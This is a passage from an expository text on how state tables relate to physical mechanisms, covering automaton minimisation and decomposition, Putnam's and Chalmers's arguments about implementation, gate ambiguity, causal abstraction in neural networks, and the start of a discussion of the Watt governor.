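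The smallest automaton for a given behaviour is unique, apart from the names of its states. By the time of Krohn and Rhodes (1965), in *Algebraic Theory of Machines. I*, this was one of the "well-known elementary results" of the field. The *Myhill–Nerode theorem*, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957, arrives at the same automaton without assuming any machine to begin with. It applies to behaviours with a yes-or-no output, such as a lamp. Call two histories of input equivalent if no continuation would leave the lamp on after one and off after the other. If the lamp comes on at every sixth pulse, histories of 1 and 7 pulses are equivalent. Histories of 1 and 4 pulses aren't, because two more pulses turn the lamp on only in the second case. There are six classes of equivalent histories, and the smallest automaton has one state for each. (Researchers have since based tests of language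 models on this theorem.)

The theorem also identifies behaviours that no finite automaton can produce. Suppose a box has an "up" button and a "down" button, and its lamp is on exactly when the numbers of up and down presses are equal. Five downs turn the lamp on after 5 ups but not after 8, so those two histories belong to different classes. The same argument works for any two different numbers of ups, so there are infinitely many classes.

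In practice, one limit on inferring a state table from behaviour is that nobody observes a machine's complete behaviour. Moore proved that no finite set of experiments can identify a machine without further information, such as an upper bound on its number of states. A box that has acted as a modulo-6 counter for a million pulses might contain a second counter that stops it at the next pulse.

The other limit applies even to someone who knows the whole behaviour. The machine in the box may have more states than the smallest table, like the drinks machine with two idle states. If the contact at position 3 of the six-position ratchet wheel wears out, the lamp comes on at every sixth pulse instead of every third. Changing only one state of the three-state table could not produce this simple fault.

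### Splitting a table into independent parts

In the 1960s, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns worked out when a state table can be split into smaller ones. A *partition* divides the states into blocks that don't overlap. Hartmanis and Stearns said that a partition has the *substitution property* if, whenever two states share a block, each input takes both to states that also share a block. In symbols, if p ≡ q then δ(p, x) ≡ δ(q, x) for every input x. The blocks of such a partition are the states of a smaller automaton, because the current block and the input determine the next block.

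Two trivial partitions always have this property but are useless: one puts every state in a single block, and the other gives each state its own block. Gaži and Rovan restate the main result about the others, which is that an automaton splits into two independent parts, each with fewer states than the original, if and only if it has two non-trivial partitions that the transitions respect, and no two states share a block in both.

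A counter modulo 6 passes this test. One partition separates the even states {0, 2, 4} from the odd states {1, 3, 5}, and a pulse takes each block to the other. The other partition groups states by their remainder after division by 3 into {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}, and a pulse takes each block to the next. No two states share a block in both partitions.

| | Remainder 0 | Remainder 1 | Remainder 2 |
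|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Odd | 3 | 1 | 5 |

A counter modulo 2 and a counter modulo 3 can therefore together replace a counter modulo 6, without any connection between them. If their states are p and r, the state of the original is 3p + 4r, modulo 6. The split also works if an input can add any whole number instead of just 1. Zimmermann (2020), in *On Krohn-Rhodes Theory for Semiautomata*, gives the general reason, which is that the remainders of two integers determine the remainder of their sum.

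A counter modulo 4 fails the test because the theorem requires two suitable non-trivial partitions and the counter has only one. If a partition puts 0 and 1 in the same block, a pulse takes them to 1 and 2, so 1 and 2 must share a block too, and so must 2 and 3. All four states then end up in one block. The same happens with any other pair of neighbours, including 3 and 0. If 0 and 2 share a block, a pulse takes them to 1 and 3, and another takes those to 2 and 0, so the partition {0, 2}, {1, 3} is suitable.

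Extra states wouldn't help. With pulses as the only input, an independent part with fewer than four states must settle into a cycle of one, two or three states. Once they have settled, any collection of such parts returns to the same state every six pulses, whereas six pulses advance a modulo 4 counter by two.

The same reasoning covers counters with any number of states n. If two states d steps apart share a block, then so do all states d steps apart, so each block contains the states with the same remainder modulo some divisor of n. A counter therefore splits into smaller independent counters if n has at least two different prime factors, like 6 or 12, but not if n is a power of a prime, like 4, 8 or 9.

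### Counters in series

The single partition of the counter modulo 4 is still useful. Let x be 0 in the even states and 1 in the odd states. A counter modulo 2 can keep track of x on its own. Knowing x leaves two possibilities for the state, so a second component with two states, y, is enough to settle which it is. If the state is q = 2y + x, a pulse changes the two components as follows:

x′ = x + 1 (mod 2)
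y′ = y + x (mod 2)

| State q | y | x | Does y flip? | Next y | Next x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | No | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 0 | 0 |

This is ordinary binary counting, in which y flips only when there is a carry from x. The carry is necessary because the current value of y doesn't determine its next value. The value of y divides the states into the blocks {0, 1} and {2, 3}, and a pulse takes states 0 and 1 to different blocks.

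The table doesn't determine this design, though. *From Relation to Emulation and Interpretation* (Egri-Nagy and Nehaniv, 2024) describes a decomposition in which the first component keeps the information that a grouping preserves, and the second restores what the grouping lost. The names of the second component's states are arbitrary, and they can mean different things depending on the state of the first. So we could keep y the same in the even states but swap its values in the odd ones, making y = 1 in state 1 and y = 0 in state 3. Across the four transitions, y now flips when x is 0 and stays the same when x is 1. Read as a binary number, the pair counts downwards, and x passes on a borrow. Both designs have two two-state components connected in series, and both realise the four-state table exactly. But if somebody holds x at 1, y flips at every pulse in the first design and never flips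 in the second.

The binary counter also shows that deriving a table from the parts requires knowing the timing. In a *ripple counter*, a common and cheap design, the change in x from 1 to 0 makes y flip, so y changes slightly later than x. Between states 1 and 2, the counter briefly has x = 0 and y = 0, which is state 0. An engineer who reads the counter only after it has settled gets the four-state table, but one who reads it continuously needs a table with more transitions.

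### More states than the original

More tables can be split if the parts may have more joint states than the original. Gaži and Rovan give the example of an automaton that accepts a string if it consists of a run of a's followed by at least one b, and the number of each letter is a multiple of four (zero a's are allowed). The smallest such automaton has nine states: four for counting the a's, four for counting the b's, and one for strings that no further letters can make acceptable. It cannot be split into independent parts of the kind in the theorem. But two smaller automata can together recognize the same strings. One checks the order of the letters and counts the a's, the other counts the b's, and a string is accepted if both accept it.

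This works because the second automaton keeps counting b's in a string that has already failed. The pair can reach 12 joint states, four of which correspond to the original's single failure state. So whether a table has parts depends partly on whether the joint states must match the table's states one to one.

Krohn and Rhodes proved a much more general theorem of this kind. It concerns *cascades*, in which each component can respond to the states of the components before it but never to those after it. For two levels, Egri-Nagy and Nehaniv write the effect of an input as

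(x, y) · (s, d) = (x · s, y · d(x)).

Here s is the input's effect on the first component, and d(x) is its effect on the second component when the first is in state x. In the binary counter, s flips x, d(0) leaves y unchanged, and d(1) flips y.

The *Krohn–Rhodes theorem* is that every finite automaton can be simulated by a cascade of two kinds of component. One kind is a *resettable memory*, which holds one bit that an input can leave alone, set to 0 or set to 1. Setting the bit erases its previous value. The other kind never erases information, because each input only rearranges its states, as a pulse does in a counter. The possible rearrangements form a *group*, which means that they include the reverse of each one and the result of doing any two in succession. A group is *simple* if it can't be broken down into smaller groups, much as a prime number can't be broken down into smaller factors.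 Examples include the group of a counter modulo a prime number and the group of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses the theorem to show that transformers can simulate many automata with far fewer layers than there are inputs.

The drinks machine from the previous section shows how strange these components can be. A nickel always switches the machine between S1 and S2, as a counter modulo 2 would. A dime always leaves it in S1, as a reset would. A component of either kind can't do both, so the cascade needs two:

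- The first component is a counter modulo 2, which flips with every nickel and ignores dimes.
- The second is a resettable memory, which ignores nickels and copies the counter's current state whenever a dime arrives.

The machine is in S2 when the two components differ, and in S1 when they agree. Suppose both start at 0. A nickel changes the counter to 1, so they differ and the credit is 5 cents. A dime then sets the memory to 1, so they agree again. Another nickel changes the counter back to 0, so they differ again.

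This cascade reproduces every transition in Block's table, but it has four joint states instead of two, and its components have little in common with the five parts of the functional explanation. One component holds whether the total number of nickels since the machine was switched on is odd, and the other holds whether that total was odd when the last dime arrived. Neither holds the credit. This would be a strange way to build a drinks machine, and the theorem does not imply that anyone has built one like it.

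### What the theorem determines

A table does place some limits on its cascades, and Krohn and Rhodes showed how to read some of them off from its loops. The relevant loops have a prime number of states, and the machine goes round them when a sequence of inputs is repeated. If there are no such loops, a cascade of resettable memories and one-step delays can simulate the machine. If the loops have only one or two different prime lengths, or if all their lengths are odd primes, it is enough to add counters modulo each length. But a machine that tracks every possible reordering of five objects has loops of lengths 2, 3 and 5, and counters are not enough for it.

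The counter modulo 4 has loops of length 2, because two pulses take it from 0 to 2 and two more take it back. So does the drinks machine, since two nickels return it to where it started. If the price goes up to 15 cents and the machine still keeps the credit and gives change, three nickels take the credit from 0 to 5, to 10 and back to 0, which is a loop of length 3. There is also a loop of length 2, because the first dime makes the credit 10 cents and the second buys a drink. The machine's cascade therefore needs a counter modulo 3 as well as one modulo 2. In the five-part machine, the owner only has to change one number. The new price changes the algebraic description in a way that hardly matters to a repairer, because the algebra describes how the transitions combine, whereas the functional explanation describes what each part contributes to selling a drink.

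Krohn and Rhodes also found how large the components must be. If no component can influence an earlier one, a counter modulo 5 needs at least one component with five or more states, however many components a designer uses. Engineers regularly build such counters from three two-state components by allowing feedback, so that each component's next state may depend on the current states of all three. So "indivisible" in this theory means indivisible without feedback, and a circuit diagram may show smaller parts.

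Egri-Nagy and Nehaniv observe that merely requiring a cascade to simulate the original system "leaves the solution space huge". One of their examples has five states and a single input, which moves 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and swaps 4 and 5. A standard decomposition method gives the first component five states, each of which specifies a state that the original is *not* in. The second component specifies which of the other four it is in. Together the components have 5 × 4 = 20 joint states, four for each original state, and both the cycle of three and the swap appear in both components. An analyst who treated this cascade as a list of parts would count two mechanisms for cycling, although the table needs only one.

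Stricter methods avoid some of this redundancy. The *holonomy* method examines how inputs map sets of states to one another, and its solutions are essentially the same apart from some choices of representatives and some freedom in where components go. But the number of sets it has to examine can grow as fast as 2ⁿ for n states, so a machine with 20 states could require over a million. Egri-Nagy and Nehaniv propose letting the analyst choose the first component, perhaps from knowledge of what the system does, and computing the second. This is practical, and it makes explicit that the choice of parts comes from outside the table. A more restrictive method gives a more definite answer, but that answer is no more likely to match the hardware.

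### Six states in three bits

Most digital hardware stores its state in elements that hold one bit each. Three bits have eight patterns, so they can store the state of a counter modulo 6 and leave two patterns unused. There are eight choices of pattern for state 0, seven for state 1, and so on, which gives 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 8!/2! = 20,160 codings. Some differ only in the order of the bits or in which value of each bit counts as 0. There are 3! × 2³ = 48 ways to make such changes, so if codings that differ only in these ways are counted as one, 20,160/48 = 420 remain.

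The codings lead to different wiring. Here are three of them.

| State | Binary | Separate counters | Twisted ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 001 | 101 | 100 |
| 2 | 010 | 010 | 110 |
| 3 | 011 | 100 | 111 |
| 4 | 100 | 001 | 011 |
| 5 | 101 | 110 | 001 |

In the binary coding, the last bit is a counter modulo 2, and the first two bits are a counter modulo 3 that advances only when it receives a carry, so the two counters are in series. In the second coding, the first bit records whether the state is odd, and the other two hold its remainder after division by 3, so the two counters are unconnected. In the *twisted ring*, each pulse shifts the bits one place to the right and puts the opposite of the old last bit at the front, so each bit depends on another and the connections form a loop.

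All three codings have the partition into even and odd states, because the state table determines it. In the first two, a single bit records whether the state is even or odd, but no single bit does in the twisted ring, where the state is odd when an odd number of the three bits are 1. So a partition that the transitions respect identifies a quantity that one could track separately, but the hardware needn't have a separate part for it. Only 144 of the 20,160 codings, or one in 140, keep the odd–even distinction in one bit and the remainder modulo 3 in the other two.

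The designs also differ in what happens after a fault. If electrical noise puts the twisted ring into the unused pattern 010, it will alternate between 010 and 101, another unused pattern, with each pulse until somebody resets it. A designer of separate counters could make the unused patterns lead back into the normal cycle. The six-state table has no rows for these patterns, so it doesn't determine how a circuit behaves after such a fault.

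An engineer who knows the components, their connections and their timing can calculate the state table. The table can rule out some arrangements, such as independent two-state parts for a counter modulo 4, but choosing among the rest requires facts about the hardware. An engineer who knows the coding can work out how each bit must change during normal counting, but not which gates change it. If the coding is unknown, interventions can narrow it down, such as holding one bit at 0 while continuing to send pulses. With separate counters, holding the odd–even bit leaves the other two cycling. In the binary design, holding the last bit stops the other two because no carry occurs, while holding the first two leaves the last one flipping. In the twisted ring, holding any one bit stops the other two within two pulses.

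## A rock and an ambiguous logic gate: descriptions that fit too many systems

A concrete system realises a state table if somebody can match its states to those in the table, and an observer has a lot of freedom in deciding what counts as a state. In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object therefore realises every finite automaton without inputs. Putnam had once proposed that mental states are states in a machine table. If his later argument is right, and if running some automaton of this kind is enough for having a mind, then a rock has a mind.

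### Putnam's argument

A simplified traffic light has three states, in which red leads to green, green to amber, and amber back to red. Under Putnam's method, a rock counts as realising this state-transition table between 12:00 and 12:06.

1. The rock's *maximal state* at a given moment is its complete physical condition, in perfect detail.
2. The rock is never in the same maximal state twice. Putnam's reason was that radiation and gravity from natural clocks constantly affect every ordinary object.
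3. Let s₁ be the set of maximal states that the rock goes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₆. Because of step 2, these sets don't overlap.
4. Say that the rock is "red" when it is in s₁ or s₄, "green" when it is in s₂ or s₅, and "amber" when it is in s₃ or s₆.

| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
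| Physical states | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ |
| Group | Red | Green | Amber | Red | Green | Amber |

The rock now goes through the traffic light's states in the right order. Putnam also argued that each state causes the next, because someone who knew the laws of nature, the rock's condition and all the influences on it from outside could work out what followed. Grouping the sets differently makes the same rock realise a different automaton. (Putnam's own example alternates between two states for seven minutes.)

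Putnam concluded that, for automata with inputs and outputs, any object with the right outputs for its inputs realises every automaton that has those inputs and outputs. This does not imply that a rock can work as a drinks machine, but it is still a strong claim. A drinks machine might have one idle state, or two that respond to coins in the same way, and if Putnam is right, there is no fact about which it has.

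### Transitions that never happened

The obvious objection is that the groups are artificial, since the physical states in s₁ and s₄ need not have anything special in common. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, did not rely on it because he doubted that anyone could draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states. He argued instead that a transition rule covers more than what happens on one occasion. If the rule is that green leads to amber, the system would go from green to amber however it came to be green.

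The rock fails this test. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:02, the rock would have been slightly cooler, and its state might not have belonged to any of the six sets. So the rock's "transition" from green to amber depended on the weather. Putnam's argument about causes doesn't help, because it relies on a predictor who knows the outside influences during both the current minute and the next.

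The other failure concerns states that never occur. Suppose the traffic light also has a flashing amber state, which someone must switch on and which leads to red. The rock was never in a state that step 4 could match to flashing amber, so nothing about the rock corresponds to this row of the table. In Chalmers's terms, the rock reflects only a *trace* of the automaton, the series of states in one run.

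Chalmers then showed that Putnam's argument is easy to repair. The object needs a clock, which reliably goes through a series of different states, and a dial, which stays in whichever state someone puts it in. A mark on a rock could serve as a dial. Let [i, j] be the state in which the clock is at i and the dial at j. If the dial is at 1, we can call [1, 1] red, [2, 1] green, [3, 1] amber, [4, 1] red, and so on. Flashing amber is still unused, so we call [1, 2] flashing amber, [2, 2] red, [3, 2] green, and so on. Every transition now holds reliably, including those that would have occurred with the dial at 2. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore realises every automaton without inputs.

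He concluded that automata without inputs are a poor way to describe a mind. Their tables consist of chains of states that end in loops, which is too little structure to rule out many systems. When an automaton has inputs, the clock and dial are no longer enough to implement it, because the clock advances in the same way whichever coin a customer inserts.

But a different addition has almost the same effect. Suppose a drinks machine with the right outputs also prints a record of every coin. Each possible history of coins leaves the machine in a different physical state, and an observer can sort these states into the rows of any table that gives the same sales. The transitions then hold for every series of coins, including those that nobody inserts. If the machine also has a dial for any rows left over, it realises all these tables at once. Chalmers's example is a device that outputs 0 whatever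 number it receives. If it has a dial and a memory of its inputs, it also realises an automaton that checks whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 in either case. He found this counterintuitive but accepted that it follows from the definition.

### States made of components

His remedy was to use a more detailed kind of table. The state of a *combinatorial-state automaton* is a list of components, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], each with several possible values. A separate rule for each component determines its next value from the current values of all the components and the input. To realise such an automaton, a physical system must have a separate region for each component, and the rules must hold for every combination of values.

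The binary counter in the previous section is a small example. Its component x flips at every pulse, and its component y flips only when x is 1, so together they count modulo 4. A ratchet wheel with four positions also realises the four-state table. An observer could say that x is 1 in positions 1 and 3 and that y is 1 in positions 2 and 3, and every transition would be correct. But x and y are both facts about the whole wheel, so the wheel doesn't realise the combinatorial-state automaton. Chalmers showed that some requirement to keep the components independent is essential, because without one, any system that realised the plain table would automatically realise the version with components.

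A combinatorial-state automaton is still a state-transition explanation, but like a functional explanation, it specifies how many parts there are and which parts affect which. It doesn't specify what each part contributes to a capacity of the whole, or even what to call the part's states. The previous section also described a counter in which y flips when x is 0, so x passes on a borrow instead of a carry. If we swap the names of x's two states, this counter follows the same rules as the one that carries.

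Chalmers left two problems open. First, the definition still admits some strange systems. Suppose each of three components keeps a complete record of what all three contained at every earlier step. An observer can then group these records to match any automaton with three components. Such a system would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps, so it will never occur in practice, but he thought a good definition should exclude it. He suggested requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition but did not work out what "uniform" would mean. Second, the definition may exclude too much. A computer with virtual memory stores a value wherever there is free space, so the value has no fixed region of its own. He thought a weaker condition than separate regions might be enough.

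Researchers also disagree about whether events that never occur should matter at all. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defended a weaker version of Putnam's result: over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program. Maudlin had raised a similar difficulty in 1989. It is hard to see how blocking a connection in a currently idle part of the brain could change what the person is experiencing. These arguments concern consciousness, and they have much less force when the aim is to explain how something works, since an explanation of a drinks machine has to cover how it would respond to coins that nobody has inserted yet.

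### One gate, two functions

Functional explanations have a similar problem, because the physical facts about a part may fit more than one function. Suppose a part has two input wires and one output wire, each at either a high or a low voltage. The output is high only when both inputs are high.

| Inputs | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
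| Low, high | Low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| High, low | Low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high means 1, the part computes AND, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high means 0, it computes OR, because the output is 1 when at least one input is 1. Engineers call these two conventions positive and negative logic.

Even if someone chooses the convention for each wire separately, one of the four rows always has a different output from the other three, so the part can't compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 in two rows and 0 in the other two. This agrees with Miłkowski's view that people's interests influence which functions they ascribe to a thing, but those ascriptions can still be false.

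Shagrir (2006), in *Why we view the brain as a computer*, pointed out that very simple devices can implement very different automata at the same time. In an example from his earlier work, a device outputs 5 to 10 volts if both inputs are above 5, less than 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 volts otherwise. An observer who counts everything below 5 volts as 0 will find that the device computes AND, while one who counts only voltages below 2.5 as 0 will find that it computes OR. If the inputs are 1 volt and 7 volts, for example, the output might be 4 volts, which is 0 for the first observer and 1 for the second. The observers group the voltages differently, as well as labeling them differently.

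Philosophers have proposed several solutions:

- *Content.* Shagrir argued that what a system's states represent helps to determine which computation it performs. If a voltage above 5 represents "yes" and anything lower represents "no", the device computes AND.
- *Context.* Gualtiero Piccinini looked to the device's interactions with the things around it. If the output opens a valve only above 5 volts, the relevant boundary is at 5 volts.
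- *Physical structure.* Joe Dewhurst argued in 2018 that we can tell a computer's digits apart by their physical differences alone. On this view, the two-voltage part is one kind of processor whichever label it has, and whether to call it AND or OR is a further question.
- *Indeterminacy.* Nir Fresco, Jack Copeland and Marty Wolf argued in 2021 that the physical behaviour of a system often leaves it indeterminate which function the system computes. They suggested that one structure in the brain might perform several cognitive functions in this way.

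Content and context don't always determine a single function. Suppose a drinks machine contains the two-voltage part. One input is high when there is enough credit, and the other when Coke is in stock. A high output opens the dispenser, and a low output turns on a lamp marked "not available". For the dispenser, the part computes "enough credit AND in stock". For the lamp, it computes "too little credit OR out of stock". Both descriptions are correct, and a repairer might use either.

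It would also make no difference whether the repairer used the AND or the OR label. Both predict the same voltages in every row, even if somebody forces one of the wires low, so they express the same explanation in two notations. Shagrir's device with three ranges is a more serious case. Someone who knows only that it computes AND can't predict whether the output will be 1 volt or 4, and someone who knows only that it computes OR can't distinguish 4 volts from 7. Dewhurst's approach of recording all three ranges and treating each label as a partial summary seems best here.

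This ambiguity matters more in the philosophy of mind, because if having a mind depends only on implementing the right automaton, a system that implements several automata at once might have several minds. Chalmers accepted this possibility, at least for a computer that runs two programs, but Shagrir argued that such cases undermine the theory.

### Causal abstraction

Both problems arise in neural networks. There are countless ways to group a network's activations into states, and nobody has labelled its units with their functions. Researchers have responded much as Chalmers did, by requiring an explanation to correctly predict what would happen under changes that don't normally occur. *Causal abstraction* makes this requirement precise. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain it as follows.

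A *causal model* is a set of variables with a rule for each one, which calculates its value from the values of others. An *intervention* replaces one or more of these rules, usually with a fixed value. Let L be a detailed model, such as a neural network, and H a simpler one, such as an algorithm. H abstracts L if there is a map τ from the values of L's variables to the values of H's, and a map ω from interventions on L to interventions on H, such that

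τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. "Run" stands for the values that all the variables end up with. So altering the network and translating the result must lead to the same place as translating the alteration and running the algorithm.

Suppose the task is to decide whether two pairs of symbols show the same relation. AA and BB do, since the symbols in each pair match. AB and CD also do, since the symbols in each pair differ, but AA and CD don't. Psychologists have given versions of this task to children and chimpanzees. One algorithm computes B₁ and B₂, which represent whether the symbols match in the first and second pairs respectively, and then checks whether B₁ and B₂ are equal.

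Geiger and colleagues give a small network that carries out this algorithm on four inputs, each of which is 0 or 1. Its first layer has four units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

If p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₃ + h₄, the rest of the network calculates

y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q)).

An output of 0 means "same relation", and a positive output means "different". The last term has to be subtracted, because adding it would make the network wrongly output "different" when neither pair matched. B₁ corresponds to the units h₁ and h₂ together, and is true when they are equal. B₂ corresponds to h₃ and h₄ in the same way.

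An *interchange intervention* tests this correspondence using a form of activation patching in which the algorithm provides the prediction. The experimenter runs the network on a base input, sets the units for one variable to the values they take on a source input, and compares the output with the algorithm's output after the same swap. Suppose the base is 1, 1, 0, 0, where both pairs match, and the source is 1, 0, 1, 0, where neither does. If we copy B₂ from the source into the base, B₁ stays true and B₂ becomes false, so the algorithm should answer "different".

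| Run | h₁ to h₄ | p | q | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Same |
| Source | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Same |
| Base with h₃ and h₄ from source | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | Different |

The network gives the predicted answer. Both ordinary runs end in "same", so copying the source's answer couldn't have produced this result. Researchers repeat such swaps many times and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

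Networks that learn the task from data are rarely organized this neatly. Geiger and colleagues report that in one such network, researchers could not find any set of units that corresponded to B₁ or B₂ until they rotated the activations, that is, described them along new axes that each combine many units. They then found both variables. In *distributed alignment search*, a computer learns a rotation for which the swaps have the predicted effects. The experimenter rotates the activations, swaps some of the new coordinates, and rotates back.

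### Any algorithm in any network

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction says that the change of coordinates has to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if it can be any reversible function at all. They proved that one can then align a network perfectly with any algorithm for its task, given five assumptions:

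- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
- In every layer, there are some activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers.

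The second assumption makes the network much like the drinks machine that records every coin on a roll of paper. Each input produces distinct activations, so a map can work like a lookup table that assigns them whatever values the algorithm's variables should have. Swaps can also create combinations of values that no ordinary input produces. The proof matches each combination to an unused pattern of activations from which the network happens to give the required answer. There are always enough of these patterns, because they are uncountable and the combinations are countable.

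The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps from data. They compared three kinds of map, which left the units unchanged, rotated them, or passed them through a reversible neural network. One test used the task about pairs, with four numbers for each symbol and a small network that was over 99% accurate. With rotations, the two algorithms that compare pairs fitted the third layer much less well than the earlier layers, which seemed to show where the network held the variables. With the non-linear maps, the fit was almost perfect in every layer. Even on an untrained network with random weights, the most complex maps reached over 80%.

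A more telling experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. P, Q and R stand for whether each of three pairs matches. The formulas (P and Q) or (Q and R), and Q and (P or R), always have the same value but different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the intermediate results of the first formula in its second layer. With rotations, the first formula fitted that layer perfectly, while the second reached only about 75%. When they trained a network on the second formula instead, the first reached only about 65%. Rotations, the simpler maps, therefore identified the right algorithm both times. With non-linear maps, both formulas fitted both networks almost perfectly.

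They found the same problem in Pythia, a family of small language models, on sentences like the one about John, Mary and the drink. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps fitted the algorithm perfectly to models of all four sizes before any training. The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, yet a map with eight layers fitted the algorithm to it almost perfectly from the start. A network with random weights can't be using an algorithm for a task it can't do, so the map must have produced the fit.

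One algorithm, which copies the first symbol and calculates the answer from the copy in one step, stayed near 50% accuracy with every kind of map. When trained on only 1,000 examples, however, a non-linear map reached over 99% accuracy on those same examples. Sutter and colleagues concluded that their maps probably lacked the capacity for the complicated function described in the proof. So not every algorithm fits every network in practice, but a poor fit may be due to the limits of the map rather than the network.

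### Which maps to allow

The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. One argument for this is that later layers can easily use information in that form. Another is that a rotation can't compute much on its own, so a good fit is more likely to come from the network rather than from the map. But Sutter and colleagues found that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the language model did on the task itself, so the restriction isn't a complete safeguard. Linear maps can also miss real variables. Small recurrent networks that repeat a series of symbols can store each symbol in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size, and no rotation will separate the two. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model.

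Another option is to allow complex maps but penalize their complexity. Researchers had already debated this for probes, because a powerful probe can also learn a task that the network isn't doing. They proposed control tasks and measures of complexity, but never agreed on how much accuracy should justify a given amount of complexity.

It also helps to test a map on unfamiliar inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the non-linear map no longer fitted the random language model. It still fitted the trained model perfectly, and a linear map did reasonably well. This is good evidence that the random model's map had depended on particular names. But the new inputs have to differ from the old ones in the right way. In the experiment with P, Q and R, the researchers also tested the maps on new inputs, but drew them at random in the same way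 as the old ones, and both formulas still fitted.

Geiger and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the theorem. They define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps, so a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm abstracts the system after some permitted change of variables. They are willing to accept this definition even if the class is unlimited and almost every network implements almost every algorithm. An experimenter can still use the map to control the system in terms of the algorithm, they argue, though the map may not provide a good explanation.

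They illustrate this with a circuit that solves the task about pairs. One part, D₁, records whether the first pair match, but nothing else uses it. Another part, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No part records whether the second pair match. Yet an observer can define B₂ as "D₁ and D₂ are equal", and with this change of variables the circuit implements the two-step algorithm. But to set B₁ to false, an experimenter has to set D₁ to false and also rewire D₂ so that it computes whether the second pair differ, which is much more like building a new circuit than adjusting a part of the old one.

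According to Geiger and colleagues, people resist saying that this circuit uses the two-step algorithm because the description would be a poor guide to new cases. Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces. If she really compares each pair and then compares the results, she should also manage with arrows pointing up and down, provided she can tell them apart. The same reasoning applies to a language model that can decide whether a price lies between two others and is then given prices in Turkish lira. A map that follows how the system works should help predict such cases, unlike an arbitrary one. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions to vary with the kind of system and the kind of task.

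This is a sensible standard for explanations, although it means the word "implements" conveys little information. It also affects whether content can settle which computation a system performs. In an artificial network, an analyst usually infers what an internal variable represents from its causal role, as Geiger and colleagues do for B₂. If the choice of map determines that role, content can't be independent evidence for the map.

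In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question whether a network has one true decomposition. They recommend judging decompositions by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. This is reasonable for descriptions at different levels of detail, such as a drinks machine's parts and the gears inside them. But it doesn't justify the alignment between a random network and an algorithm for naming the right person, because that alignment fails on new names.

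Researchers can also compare networks without naming an algorithm. Sun and Toneva, who regard alignment with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient, used their similarity score to compare models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on the sentences about John and Mary. Pairs from the same family averaged 0.73 in one family and 0.92 in the other, but pairs from different families averaged only 0.13, which agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. This method still depends on a choice of map, because it measures how well a linear function can turn one network's activations into another's.

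## A steam governor and recurrent networks: systems with continuous states

A drinks machine's credit goes from 0 to 5 cents without passing through 3. Most physical systems change more smoothly. An engine's speed has no next value, so nobody could list its states in a table, and it isn't obvious that such a system works in steps at all. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor of early steam engines to argue that thinking might be a continuous process of this kind.

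### The Watt governor

A steam engine speeds up when its load falls or its fire burns hotter, which is bad for the machines it drives. James Watt controlled the speed with a device borrowed from windmills. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms hanging from it, each with a metal ball on its end. The faster the spindle turns, the higher the arms swing. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve, so rising arms close the valve and slow the engine, while falling arms open it.

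Van Gelder gave this equation for the angle θ between the arms and the spindle:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

The left side is the angle's acceleration. On the right, ω is the engine's speed and n is the gearing between flywheel and spindle, so nω is the speed of the spindle. The first term is the outward effect of the rotation. It contains sin θ because the push on the balls grows with their distance from the spindle, and cos θ because the push is horizontal and only part of it raises the arms. The second term is gravity, g, which pulls the arms down and has more effect when their length, l, is shorter. The third is friction in the hinges, which opposes the arms' movement in proportion to their speed.

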